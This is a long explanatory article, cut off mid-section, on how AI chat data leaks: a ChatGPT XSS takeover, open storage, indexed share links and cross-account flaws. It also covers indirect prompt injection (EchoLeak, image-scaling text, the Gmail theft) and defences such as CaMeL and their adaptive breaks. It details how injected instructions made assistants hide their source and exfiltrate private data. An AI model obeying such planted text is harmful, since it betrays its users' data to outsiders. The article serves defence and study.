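The conversation also contained an interactive graph. To draw it, ChatGPT loaded MathLive, a mathematics library with an on-screen keyboard whose layout can be changed by messages. MathLive did not check where these messages came from, so the preview could send it a "layout" containing the attacker's web code. MathLive then put that code into the real ChatGPT page, where it created a second frame with no sandbox, which the browser treated as part of chatgpt.com.

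Another defence, ChatGPT's content security policy, blocked scripts written directly into the page and allowed the browser to load scripts only from listed sources. But YouTube was on the list, and one of its services could return text chosen by the attacker in a form that the browser would run as a script.

The finished script could list the reader's conversations, open one the reader had never shared, and send part of it to an outside server. It could also do anything else the ChatGPT website can do for a signed-in user, so Goyal describes the result as essentially an account takeover.

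The first version of the attack was not very practical because the victim had to connect an app that the researchers controlled. The researchers then found that an ordinary shared conversation could hold both the graph and the preview. In the most reliable version, the victim still had to click "Preview" once. In a later version, the preview opened by itself, and the script ran about 4.5 seconds after the page loaded.

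KIberblick's *ChatGPT* (2026) gives the timeline. Parameter Labs found the weakness in MathLive's messages on 13 October and reported the full attack on 18 October through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find flaws. On 21 October OpenAI reproduced the attack and raised its rating from P2 to P1, or critical. OpenAI fixed one of ChatGPT's two web interfaces within two days and the other by 26 October.

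OpenAI paid a $5,000 bounty. In *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, the developer Willison (2026) considered this "a bit cheap" for such a serious flaw. That criticism seems fair, since a criminal could have sent the same link to thousands of people. OpenAI fixed the problem quickly, eight days after the report.

According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026), the researchers tested the attack only on their own accounts. KIberblick notes that the researchers did not say in their write-up whether anyone else had used the flaw before then. No victims are known, but no one has published a search for them.

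### An old web fault in a new place

In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker uses a trusted website to run a script in another visitor's browser, often by hiding the script in a comment or profile that the site stores. Web developers have been defending against XSS for more than twenty years.

Shared ChatGPT conversations had this problem before. Imperva's *XSS Marks the Spot* describes an earlier attack in which a shared conversation loaded a file that the attacker had placed in a public custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user has set up with their own instructions and documents. BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability in ChatGPT allowed for malicious SVG* describes another attack, which hid scripts in image files and worked until the end of March 2025. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* reported another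 flaw in the preview feature, since fixed, that let chat data leak despite ChatGPT's stricter Lockdown Mode.

In *Wormable Stored XSS in Genspark AI Chat*, the researcher vuvannam12082005 used a prompt to make the chat app's model write harmful web code, which the site then displayed without sanitizing it. The code ran when anyone opened the shared chat, and it could spread from one user to the next. Genspark has fixed the flaw.

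Chat software that an organisation runs on its own machines can also expose conversations. Open WebUI is a chat interface that organisations install themselves and can use offline. GCVE's *CVE-2025-46719* (2025) records that, before version 0.6.6, a script hidden in a chat message would run every time someone opened the transcript. The script could steal that reader's access token, which proves to the server that they have logged in, and an attacker could use it to take over the account. A firm that kept its prompts in-house could therefore still have had its chats stolen by a malicious employee or anyone else able to add a message.

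XSS is harder to prevent in a chat app than on most websites. A newspaper's website can remove all code from readers' comments, but a chat app has to display whatever the model writes, and users want that output to include working code, charts and formatted documents. The model may have written that code at the request of a stranger who then shared the conversation. The app therefore has to run some untrusted code and isolate it from everything else.

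KIberblick recommends three checks for developers who build preview features. Every part of the page that receives messages should verify who sent them. Previews should run in a sandbox under a separate address. The list of approved script sources should leave out any site that can be made to return an attacker's code. ChatGPT already isolated its previews this way, but the attack got around the sandbox through a library OpenAI had loaded for a different feature. Developers therefore need to repeat these checks whenever they add a library to the main page, even one unrelated to previews.

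### Storage that anyone could open

Some chats leak without any attack on the user's browser because a company has left its storage open to the public. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported finding such storage at 302.ai, a service that routes requests to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models. The files were in a "bucket", a folder in Microsoft's Azure cloud with its own access settings.

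Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) and Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026) both give the total as 17.6 million files. Fadilpašić's headline, *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (2026), gives a slightly higher number. The difference matters little, because about 22 of the 22.7 terabytes were images, video and audio rather than text.

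The chats took up little space but were probably the most sensitive of the exposed data. Cybernews found more than 144,000 chat logs, each with the user's prompts, the model's answers, the time and the cost. Some logs included dates of birth, contact details and home addresses. Another 26,000 or so compressed archives held conversation summaries and attached files. Some logs came from a customer-support chatbot run by a maker of sex dolls, whose customers had probably never heard of 302.ai.

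302.ai took the files offline after Cybernews contacted it. Tech Times UK reports that the researchers thought the exposure was probably accidental and found no evidence that criminals had downloaded anything. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because usually only a bucket's owner has the access records that would show who opened it.

A larger leak involved Codeway's Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes users' questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that a security researcher called Harry could read 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. To check their contents, Harry extracted a sample of a million messages from 60,000 users. The database held users' complete chat histories and the names they had given their chatbots.

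Codeway had misconfigured Firebase, a Google service that stores data for mobile apps. A database needs to check who a visitor is (authentication) and which records that visitor may read (authorisation). Chat & Ask AI's database gave access to "authenticated" visitors, a status almost anyone could obtain, and did not limit them to their own chats. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) describes this as a well-known and preventable error, and adds that the same leak revealed data from Codeway's other apps.

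Harry then scanned 200 iOS apps and found the same flaw in 103 of them, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. It is unclear how Harry chose the 200, so the proportion may not hold for all apps, but the mistake is clearly common. Codeway reportedly fixed its apps within hours of learning about the flaw on 20 January 2026, but the database may have been open for a long time before that.

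Unsecured storage can also expose users' accounts. Today's General Counsel's *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server* (2025) describes an unsecured server at Vyro AI, a developer in Pakistan, that leaked 116 gigabytes of live logs from three apps. The logs included authentication tokens. Anyone who copied a token that was still valid might have been able to access the user's account and read chats that weren't in the logs.

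These three leaks were ordinary web-security failures, and AI only made the contents more sensitive. The remedy is the ordinary one of denying all access to storage by default and letting each user read only their own records. A developer can test this in a few minutes by creating two accounts and trying to open one account's chats from the other, then trying again without logging in.

The leaks also show that using a well-known model does not guarantee that chats are well protected. People who chose Claude or ChatGPT in Chat & Ask AI relied on Codeway to store their conversations, regardless of how Anthropic and OpenAI protect the conversations they store themselves.

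### Shared links in search results

In July 2026, people on Reddit showed that a Google search could return conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had shared. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details, showed up* puts the number of conversations at 200 or more.

A shared chat can appear in search results without anyone breaking into the service. Its address is long and unpredictable, but it stops being secret if someone posts it on a forum or a public website. Search engines follow links from page to page, so they can then find the chat.

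Madhyamam's *സുരക്ഷാ വീഴ്ചയോ ഉപയോക്താക്കളുടെ പിഴവോ?* (2026) raises the question of whether this was a security lapse or the users' mistake. The users chose to create the links, and some may have posted them in public. But someone who sends a résumé to a friend for comments has not agreed to let a future employer find it on Google. An app's developer can foresee this misunderstanding much more easily than users can, so the developer should bear at least part of the blame.

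The app can also help prevent this by marking shared pages with an instruction not to list them in search results, which the major search engines follow. Asking search engines not to visit a page is less effective, because they may still list an address found elsewhere. Neither measure stops someone who has the link from opening the page. For private material, the app can let users choose who may read a chat and require those people to log in, or it can make links expire after a few weeks.

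People exposed documents and photo albums through public links long before chatbots existed. Chats may be worse because people often forget what is in them. Someone who shares a conversation for the useful answer at the end may not remember mentioning a diagnosis forty messages earlier. The app could help by showing the whole text before publishing it and pointing out names, addresses and medical details.

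### One customer's data in another's account

A service with many customers has to keep their data separate while running much of the same software for all of them. Caches, which keep copies of recent responses so that the server doesn't have to produce them again, often cause problems. Caching a logo is safe, but a cached list of one user's chats could be sent to another user.

In March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline to fix a flaw in open-source software that connects programs to Redis, a data store often used as a cache. According to SecurityWeek, researchers reported separate problems with ChatGPT's web cache within days. An attacker could send a victim a specially formed link. When the victim opened it, the cache stored the victim's private response as if it were a public file, and the attacker could then fetch the copy from the same address. OpenAI's first fix was incomplete, and a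 researcher who got around it could read full chats as well as their titles. OpenAI had no bug bounty programme at the time and paid no reward.

A flaw in ChatGPT became public in September 2026. ChatGPT can write and run programs, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. It runs them in containers, which are isolated environments that cannot reach the internet or each other. The programs often need extra software packages, so OpenAI let the containers fetch them from a shared internal store. Divya (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* that researchers at the security company Check Point found they could also write to this store. A container in one account could attach a note to a stored package and a container in another account could read the note, which Check Point called a "shared clipboard".

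The clipboard let two containers exchange data only if both used it, so an attacker had to make the victim's ChatGPT write to it. Check Point did this with instructions hidden in a shared conversation or a custom GPT. In the demonstration, the victim had connected a Gmail account and asked ChatGPT an unrelated question. ChatGPT answered normally, but it also fetched the victim's emails and wrote them to the clipboard for the attacker to read. The only visible sign was a small "Talked to Gmail" label, which appeared after ChatGPT had accessed the account.

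The same method could reach chat history and uploaded files, according to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026). OpenAI has since shut down the shared store. Check Point had reported six months earlier, in *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), that these containers could also leak data through a hidden path to the public internet. Blocking internet access is therefore not enough if the containers can still write to a shared internal service.

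The writable store was a conventional mistake, and companies can avoid it by making shared services read-only or giving each customer a separate copy. The other half of the attack depended on features of AI assistants. Unlike a normal email program, an assistant might search its owner's mailbox because a stranger's web page contains an instruction to do so. Divya therefore recommends requiring the user's explicit approval before an assistant uses a connected account, since a label that appears afterwards gives the user no chance to refuse.

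Mixing of data between accounts is also harder to recognise in an AI app than on a bank's website, because a chatbot that produces a stranger's name and medical details may have leaked them or made them up. Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*, discusses this problem in connection with a report that ChatGPT had exposed other users' health and personal information. OpenAI's bounty programme eventually accepted the report as critical, paid $2,000 and marked the flaw as fixed.

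Checking whether the named person exists helps only a little, because a model may have learned real names and addresses from public web pages. A better test is to put a unique invented phrase into one account and see whether it appears in another, much as Dragos did with its canary tokens. The company, unlike outsiders, can also compare a suspicious answer with its stored chats.

### Court orders and deletion

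A court can also order a company to hand over stored chats that are relevant to a lawsuit, and these may include the chats of people who have nothing to do with the dispute. It can require the company to keep records that it would normally delete. Good security doesn't prevent this disclosure, because the company can decrypt the chats and must obey the order.

A court may reduce the harm by requesting only a sample or having the company remove names first. Removing names works better for tables of figures than for conversations, where people identify themselves in passing by mentioning a street, a rare illness or a colleague. The company cannot disclose a chat that the user deleted before any order and that the company actually erased. But a preservation order can suspend later deletions, regardless of the app's settings. Companies usually make an exception for legal obligations in their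 promises about retention.

Users can still limit their exposure. ChatGPT's settings list every link a user has shared, and InternetUA advises checking the list regularly and deleting old links. It also suggests opening strangers' shared chats in a private browser tab without logging in. This would have stopped the Parameter Labs attack, which could only steal from a signed-in session. Deleting old conversations protects against most of the failures described here if the company also erases its copies. Saved memories need separate review because they can hold the same facts.

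## Hidden instructions in documents and images sent to a model

Check Point's theft of emails through ChatGPT began with a prompt injection. The victim's assistant followed instructions hidden in a shared conversation. Prompt injection is direct when the model's user writes the malicious instructions, and indirect when an outsider puts them in an email, web page, document or picture that the model reads while working for someone else. The outsider needs no access to the network, the router or the provider's storage, because the victim's own software delivers the instructions to the model.

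### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. When a carefully programmed shop website looks up a customer, it sends the database the command and the customer's name separately. The database then treats anything typed in the name box as a name.

An application combines its own instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents into one sequence of tokens, and the language model computes each new token from the whole sequence. Developers can put markers between the parts, but the markers are tokens too. The model has learned from examples to give some parts more authority than others, but this is only a strong tendency. Nothing in the model's computation prevents a sentence in a document from having the same effect as a sentence from the user.

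A model can't ignore every instruction it finds in a document. If a user asks an assistant to deal with an email from her manager, the requests in that email are the task. Microsoft (2025), in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, points out that any text in a prompt is there to influence the output. A malicious request can be worded exactly like a legitimate one and differ only in who wrote it and what it leads to. Microsoft says that the risk of prompt injection is inherent in modern language models and that detecting injections with certainty is an unsolved research problem.

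### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email, files and Teams chats. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this material by sending an employee one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the research team's own account.

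The email first had to get past a classifier, a smaller model that Microsoft had trained to spot injections. The researchers addressed the instructions to the employee and never mentioned Copilot or AI. Office workers receive many emails asking for information, so this one was hard for the classifier to distinguish from ordinary mail.

Copilot then had to retrieve the email. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). RAG systems typically turn each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings, and pick the passages closest to the user's question. A short email would be close to only a few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one, expecting the software to cut it into pieces. They gave each piece a heading on a common office topic, such as onboarding or leave of absence, followed by the same instructions. They did not know in detail how Copilot's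 retrieval worked, but this was enough to make it retrieve the email for questions on various topics.

The prompt now contained the employee's question, internal documents and an outsider's instructions. The instructions were to find the most sensitive information in the prompt and write it into the address of a link, which Copilot's model did. The outsider also instructed the model not to mention the email, so nothing in the answer indicated where the link came from.

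The secret left the company through the chat window, because the model could not send anything out itself. When an answer includes an image, the browser requests it from the address given, which can contain a secret the model has written into it. Microsoft had two safeguards against this. One removed links to outside websites from the answer, but not links written in a less common syntax of Markdown, the formatting language that chat apps use. The other, a content security policy, let the page load images only from approved sites. One of those sites belonged to Microsoft Teams and would fetch any address it received, so the browser contacted Teams, and Teams passed the secret to the attacker's server. The Parameter Labs attack on ChatGPT used YouTube in a similar way.

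Aim called this a "zero-click" attack in that the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, but the employee did have to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss described Copilot as scanning emails in the background, whereas in Ravia's account Copilot retrieves the email in response to a user's query. The difference is small for anyone who uses Copilot every day.

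Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft said it knew of no attacks on customers that used the flaw.

Hidden instructions had already worked against Copilot before the EchoLeak attack. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw, reported in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which a phishing email got Copilot to search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The victim still had to click the link, and EchoLeak's main advance was to remove that step. Willison (2025), commenting on Ravia's article, said similar attacks had already turned up in a dozen products. Reddy and Gujral (2025) are therefore too generous to the industry when they write, in *EchoLeak*, that people considered such attacks largely theoretical before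 this one.

### Which link Microsoft cut

Microsoft first tried to fix EchoLeak in April 2025, but the fix was incomplete. It fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and Aim published its findings on 11 June. Gruss told Goldman that five months was on the very high side for a fix. In its public statement, Microsoft said only that it had updated its products and was adding further protections.

Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now strips the unusual kind of link, and embedded images, from outside content before the model processes it. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts. Those options block the attack at retrieval, but they also prevent Copilot from using customers' emails in its answers.

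Microsoft's article of July 2025 doesn't mention EchoLeak, but it describes a general policy of blocking ways data can leave, including images in answers and certain untrusted links. Together, these accounts suggest that Microsoft worked mainly on the last step of the attack, the request that the browser makes automatically. An outsider's email can still influence the model, but the model should have no way to send out what it finds. Stopping the attack there is sensible because a rule about web addresses is ordinary code that gives the same result every time.

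It is difficult to find every route by which data can leak. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) described another leak from Copilot through an image and an approved Microsoft site. The attacker put the instructions in a link to Copilot's own search page, so this attack did need one click. Copilot made images in its answers harmless only once the answer was complete, and by then the browser had already requested the image. This time the approved site was Bing, whose image search fetches pictures from any address. Email subject lines often contain login codes, so even a leaked subject line could help a thief get into another account. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has fixed it.

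Some attacks send data out by routes the customer cannot see. In the ShadowLeak attack, invisible text in an email caused ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to search a Gmail inbox and send what it found to an attacker's web address. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two months after it was reported.

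Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. A company can prevent this kind of theft by removing any one of the three. For a chat assistant, the third is often the easiest to give up, since few users would miss pictures loaded from strangers' websites.

### Text that appears when a picture shrinks

Instructions can also be hidden in a picture, since many models read text in images. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) showed that someone who checks the picture beforehand can miss them, because the platform may shrink a large picture before the model sees it, and the smaller version can contain text that is invisible in the original.

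Shrinking a picture means computing each new pixel from several old ones. The simplest method, nearest neighbour, copies one old pixel and discards the rest. If a picture shrinks from 4,000 pixels to 1,000 in both width and height, each new pixel replaces a block of 16 old ones. An attacker who knows which of the 16 the software copies can control every pixel of the small picture by changing about 6% of the pixels in the large one. At full size, the changed pixels are scattered among untouched ones and look like faint noise.

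Better methods blend several pixels, but not equally. In bicubic interpolation, a new pixel *y* is a weighted sum of 16 old ones:

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*x*₁₆

The pixels near the centre have the largest weights. An attacker who wants to change *y* by an amount *d* while disturbing the original as little as possible can solve a least-squares problem. The solution changes each old pixel by *d* × *wᵢ* divided by the sum of the squared weights, so the pixels with the largest weights change most. Trail of Bits applied this idea to the dark areas of a picture. When the software shrank the picture, the dark background turned red and the letters stayed black, which made the hidden words visible.

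The general cause is aliasing. Samples taken too far apart cannot capture fine detail, and they can produce a false pattern that the eye does not see in the original. A striped shirt that shimmers on television is an example. In Trail of Bits' attack, the attacker designs the fine detail so that the false pattern forms a message.

The attacker has to know which method the platform uses, and programming libraries implement the same method differently. Trail of Bits identified the method by sending test pictures of checkerboards, circles and slanted edges and studying how the platform altered them. The attack then worked on several Google products, including Gemini's website and programming interface, Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on Genspark.

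The most serious demonstration used Gemini CLI, a command-line tool, connected to Zapier, a service that links apps. A user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, and text hidden in it led the model to email the user's calendar data to an attacker. The default configuration for the Zapier connection approved every action automatically, so the user never saw a request for permission.

The platform is at fault for hiding the instructions from the user. Ordinary software shrinks the image before the model runs, so a model that reads the words in the smaller image has read its input correctly. Training could not enable it to detect that the user saw a different image. In Vertex AI Studio, the interface still showed the large image. The model is also partly at fault for acting on the words, as it was in EchoLeak. The automatic approval then allowed a theft where there would otherwise have been only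 a strange answer.

The woman with the blood test runs little risk from a photograph she takes herself, since an attacker would have to control its pixels. The risk is higher if she uploads a chart she downloaded from a forum, because an attacker could have altered it before she got it.

Trail of Bits recommends that platforms limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. A platform that has to shrink them should show the user the exact version the model receives, including in command-line tools. Looking for a safer shrinking method is less promising because the attack is not restricted to the three common methods. A preview is easy to add and would expose the attack, but only if someone looks at it. It doesn't protect an agent that collects images from the web by itself, so Trail of Bits also recommends requiring explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive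 action.

### Filters, markings and training

Most published defences try to make the model less likely to follow the wrong instructions. One defence is a classifier that reads the outside text first and blocks anything that looks like an injection. Microsoft sells one called Prompt Shields, trained on known attacks in several languages. Classifiers are easy to add because the main model doesn't have to change. But Ravia says good collections of real injections are scarce, and injections can have almost any topic, tone or language. A stricter classifier also blocks more legitimate emails.

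Marking shows the model which text came from outside. Microsoft's version, Spotlighting, can put a random marker at each end of a document, insert a special character between all its words, or encode the whole document in a form that the model can decode. The application then instructs the model not to obey anything in the marked text. A related technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the document. Both add little overhead, but marking depends on the model following the instruction about marked text, and models follow instructions only most of the time.

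Developers can also train the model on examples of attacks until it learns to ignore them and carry on with the user's task. Because the resistance is in the model itself, every application built on the model benefits. It is uncertain whether the resistance extends to attacks unlike the examples.

Such defences have looked excellent on standard tests, usually *AgentDojo* (2024). *AgentDojo* simulates an office with 70 tools and 97 user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments. It plants injections in the data the agent reads, and these have 27 goals between them, such as sending a security code to an attacker. Its attacks are fixed, however, whereas a real attacker who fails will try something else.

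### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

The automated attacks worked by trial and error. In the search method, a language model proposed an injection, the researchers ran it against the defended system, and the model used the result to write a better one. In the reinforcement learning method, training updated the attacking model's weights as it learned what worked. This model had 32 sessions of five attempts for each example. The table shows the results.

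| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised instruction against jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to resist injections | Every case tested |
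| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections, including in agents | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether outside text distracts a model from repeating a secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

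The defenses performed far worse than in their published results. Spotlighting and sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign had reported 2%. Many of the successful injections looked mundane. One presented the malicious action as a step that company policy required before the user's task. Sandwiching doesn't help against this injection, because the extra step appears necessary to complete the user's task.

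Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt. Together they beat all 40 challenges. The researchers compared them with the automated search on a subset of the challenges, where the search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants, taken together, 100%.

These rates are not comparable across defences because the tests differed. They also measure whether an attacker with a large budget eventually finds something that works, so a 95% rate does not mean that 95 of every 100 malicious emails would succeed. For the classifiers, the automated attacker also had access to the filter's confidence score, which an outsider would not normally get.

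Still, it is realistic to assume that attackers can practise on a commercial product. An attacker cannot query the victim's Copilot but can buy a subscription and rehearse on their own account. Aim's team spent about three months working out how Copilot behaved before it had a working attack. Nasr and colleagues conclude that classifiers are useful against careless attackers as one part of a larger defence. Their results do not support a stronger claim for the rest of the 12 defences.

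### Separating commands from data

In all 12 defences, one model still both reads the untrusted text and decides what to do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes this arrangement. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models with different privileges. Several of CaMeL's designers also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, so they had some interest in showing that the alternatives fail, but the attacks are convincing evidence regardless.

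Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: find the notes, summarise them, send the result to the colleague. It never sees the notes.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it reaches the summary, it gives the notes to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools.
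3. The software records where every piece of data came from. Before each action, it checks the data against a security policy, which might forbid sending private data to anyone not authorised to read it.

An injection in the notes can corrupt the summary, but it cannot add a second email to the program, because the program was complete before any model read the notes. This protection, called control-flow integrity, prevents outside text from adding new steps, however persuasive the text is.

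Control-flow integrity alone would probably not have stopped EchoLeak. The attacker needed no extra step, only an answer containing a particular image link, and a quarantined model that read the email alongside internal files could have written one. CaMeL would need a policy that treats loading an outside image as sending data, so it too depends on someone identifying the ways data can leave.

Stronger security can mean fewer completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, where none of 629 attacks succeeded. But CaMeL finished only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%) when nobody was attacking. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, finished 59, as did a third system, Progent, though both let some attacks through. Under attack, CaMeL completed 31% of the user's tasks and SecureClaw 57%. The comparison comes from a competitor and involved adapting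 CaMeL's code to the test, so it may understate CaMeL's performance. It also lacks an undefended agent as a baseline. Even so, completing only half as many tasks as another defence would be hard to accept in an office product.

The drawback is that a program written in advance can't include a step that nobody could have foreseen without reading the notes. It can still include choices, such as replying one way if the notes mention a deadline and another way if they don't.

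CaMeL's guarantee also has gaps. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no additional security policies. A coordinating agent requested details of job applicants from a database agent and passed a summary to a messaging agent, which was supposed to send it to a colleague on Slack. An injection in the database survived into the summary. The messaging agent received the summary as part of its instructions, so its privileged model treated the injection as a command and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though every agent had worked as designed. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because data that one agent treats as untrusted reaches the next as a trusted request.

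Their solution is to apply the same separation between agents, sending instructions and data separately so that the second agent's privileged model never receives the data.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a subtler flaw in CaMeL's software. If a program does something visible only when a secret is true, an observer who sees nothing happen learns that the secret is false. CaMeL's software does not block this, so an attacker could repeat it to extract information one bit at a time. The paper describes a language that does block it, with a computer-checked proof that untrusted input can affect only results labelled as untrusted and whether the program finishes. The language also lets developers make deliberate exceptions. For example, if a model reads an email and assigns it one of a few fixed categories, the program could trust that category, since an attacker can do little harm by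 changing it to another.

### How often injections succeed now

In an October 2026 study, Peters-Gill and colleagues extended AgentDojo to groups of agents and tested five models of different strengths from several families. Without CaMeL, 12.9% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL applied to each agent separately, the rate was 0.2%, and with a new method of passing data between agents, it was zero.

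The 12.9% figure is for agents with no special protection facing attacks on a benchmark. AgentDojo's own attacks are fixed, and if the extended version uses the same kind, an attacker who could adapt would succeed considerably more often. It is also an overall figure, and individual models could differ widely from it. The 0.2% figure needs similar caution because the researchers had already built an attack that gets through individually protected agents. The low rate mostly reflects how few of the benchmark's attacks exploit that weakness.

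A low success rate can still be dangerous when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If one malicious email in a hundred succeeds, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of at least one success. In practice the attempts are not independent. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so an email that works once may work on every customer of the same product, and one that fails will probably fail everywhere.

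### Better models or better systems

One argument for relying on better models is that people don't need a separate channel for instructions. An employee can read the boss's instructions and a stranger's email in the same inbox and usually knows which to act on. A model with better judgement about who wrote what, and what the user would want, might do the same. Gruss told Goldman that researchers are working on models that distinguish instructions from data more reliably. Better models would also help with tasks that CaMeL handles badly, such as dealing with a manager's email, where the right actions depend on what the email asks for.

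People often fall for phishing emails, even though criminals can't practise on an exact copy of their victim as they can with a model. Greater ability can also help an attacker. Ravia notes that the strength of Copilot's model made it very good at following an attacker's complicated instructions. A test can only show that nobody has broken a model yet. Most of the 12 defences had reported attack success rates near zero before adaptive attacks broke them.

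System design can provide protections that don't depend on the model's judgement. For example, no wording can make an assistant send an email if it has no tool for doing so. Gruss compares today's situation to the software flaws of the 1990s, and blames agents that process trusted and untrusted data "in the same 'thought process'". Microsoft likewise advises developers to expect some attacks to succeed, and to give agents only the permissions they need, for only as long as they need them. But these protections are only as good as the designer's policies and list of ways data can leave the system. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the three CaMeL agents all got around them.

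For an assistant that can read private data and also send it elsewhere, the evidence so far favours system design, since one successful attack may be enough to cause the harm. Better models may help most by making strict designs more usable. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their protections tended to make fewer tasks fail as models became more capable, and that the loss was modest for the strongest models. A model that plans well needs to see less before it can write a good program.

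That leaves actions that the user wants but that depend on a stranger's text and could do harm. Microsoft asks the user to approve these. Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, for example, but a person has to approve and send it. This works if the person reads the draft and can see who will receive it. People who have to approve dozens of actions a day soon stop reading them, so developers should ask only about the few that matter.

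## Guessing the subject of an encrypted chat from its traffic

The owner of a Wi-Fi network can't read an encrypted chat but can record the size and arrival time of each packet, the small unit in which networks carry data. In November 2025, the security researchers Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or published Whisper Leak, an attack developed at Microsoft that uses these sizes and times to guess whether a chat is about a chosen subject. It doesn't break the encryption or recover any text.

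### Why a streamed answer leaks

Most chat services stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it, so users can start reading before the model has finished. The user's question usually travels as a single message, so the attacks infer it from the traffic that carries the answer.

The ciphers that AI services use with TLS can encrypt data of any length without rounding it up, so:

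size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* illustrates the leak with an answer about Portugal. The packet containing the token "Port" was 95 bytes long, and the next, containing "ug", was 93. Anyone who subtracts the fixed 91 bytes of wrapping from each packet learns that the tokens had four and two letters. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) attributes such leaks to systems built for speed, rather than to any defect in the encryption.

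### Rebuilding answers from token lengths

Token lengths alone leave far too many possible wordings. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "She has a ___ and a ___", with a four-letter noun in the first gap and a five-letter noun in the second. There are nearly 800,000 ways to complete it in English.

The researchers trained a language model to translate sequences of token lengths into sentences. The model used each sentence it had worked out as context for the next. They trained it on sample answers from GPT-4 because chatbots repeat stock phrases, especially at the start of an answer.

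The attack rebuilt 27% of the opening segments of 10,000 GPT-4 answers almost exactly, and its guesses for 53% were close enough in meaning to count as successes. The success rate fell to 38% for whole answers, and to 28% for openings on subjects unlike those in the training data. The standard for success was fairly loose. For example, a guess of "sleep patterns" counted when the real sentence said that alcohol could harm liver function.

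Cloudflare reproduced the researchers' examples but found that accuracy varied greatly with other answers and models. It also noted that an attacker has no way to check a guess against the real text. The attacker may therefore recover a few sentences perfectly and get many others wrong, without knowing which are right.

### Leaks from drafting ahead

Some services leak a further pattern because of speculative decoding, a technique that can double a model's speed. As Carlini and Nasr (2024) explain in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks the whole draft at once, which takes much less time than writing it. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, and drafting resumes from there.

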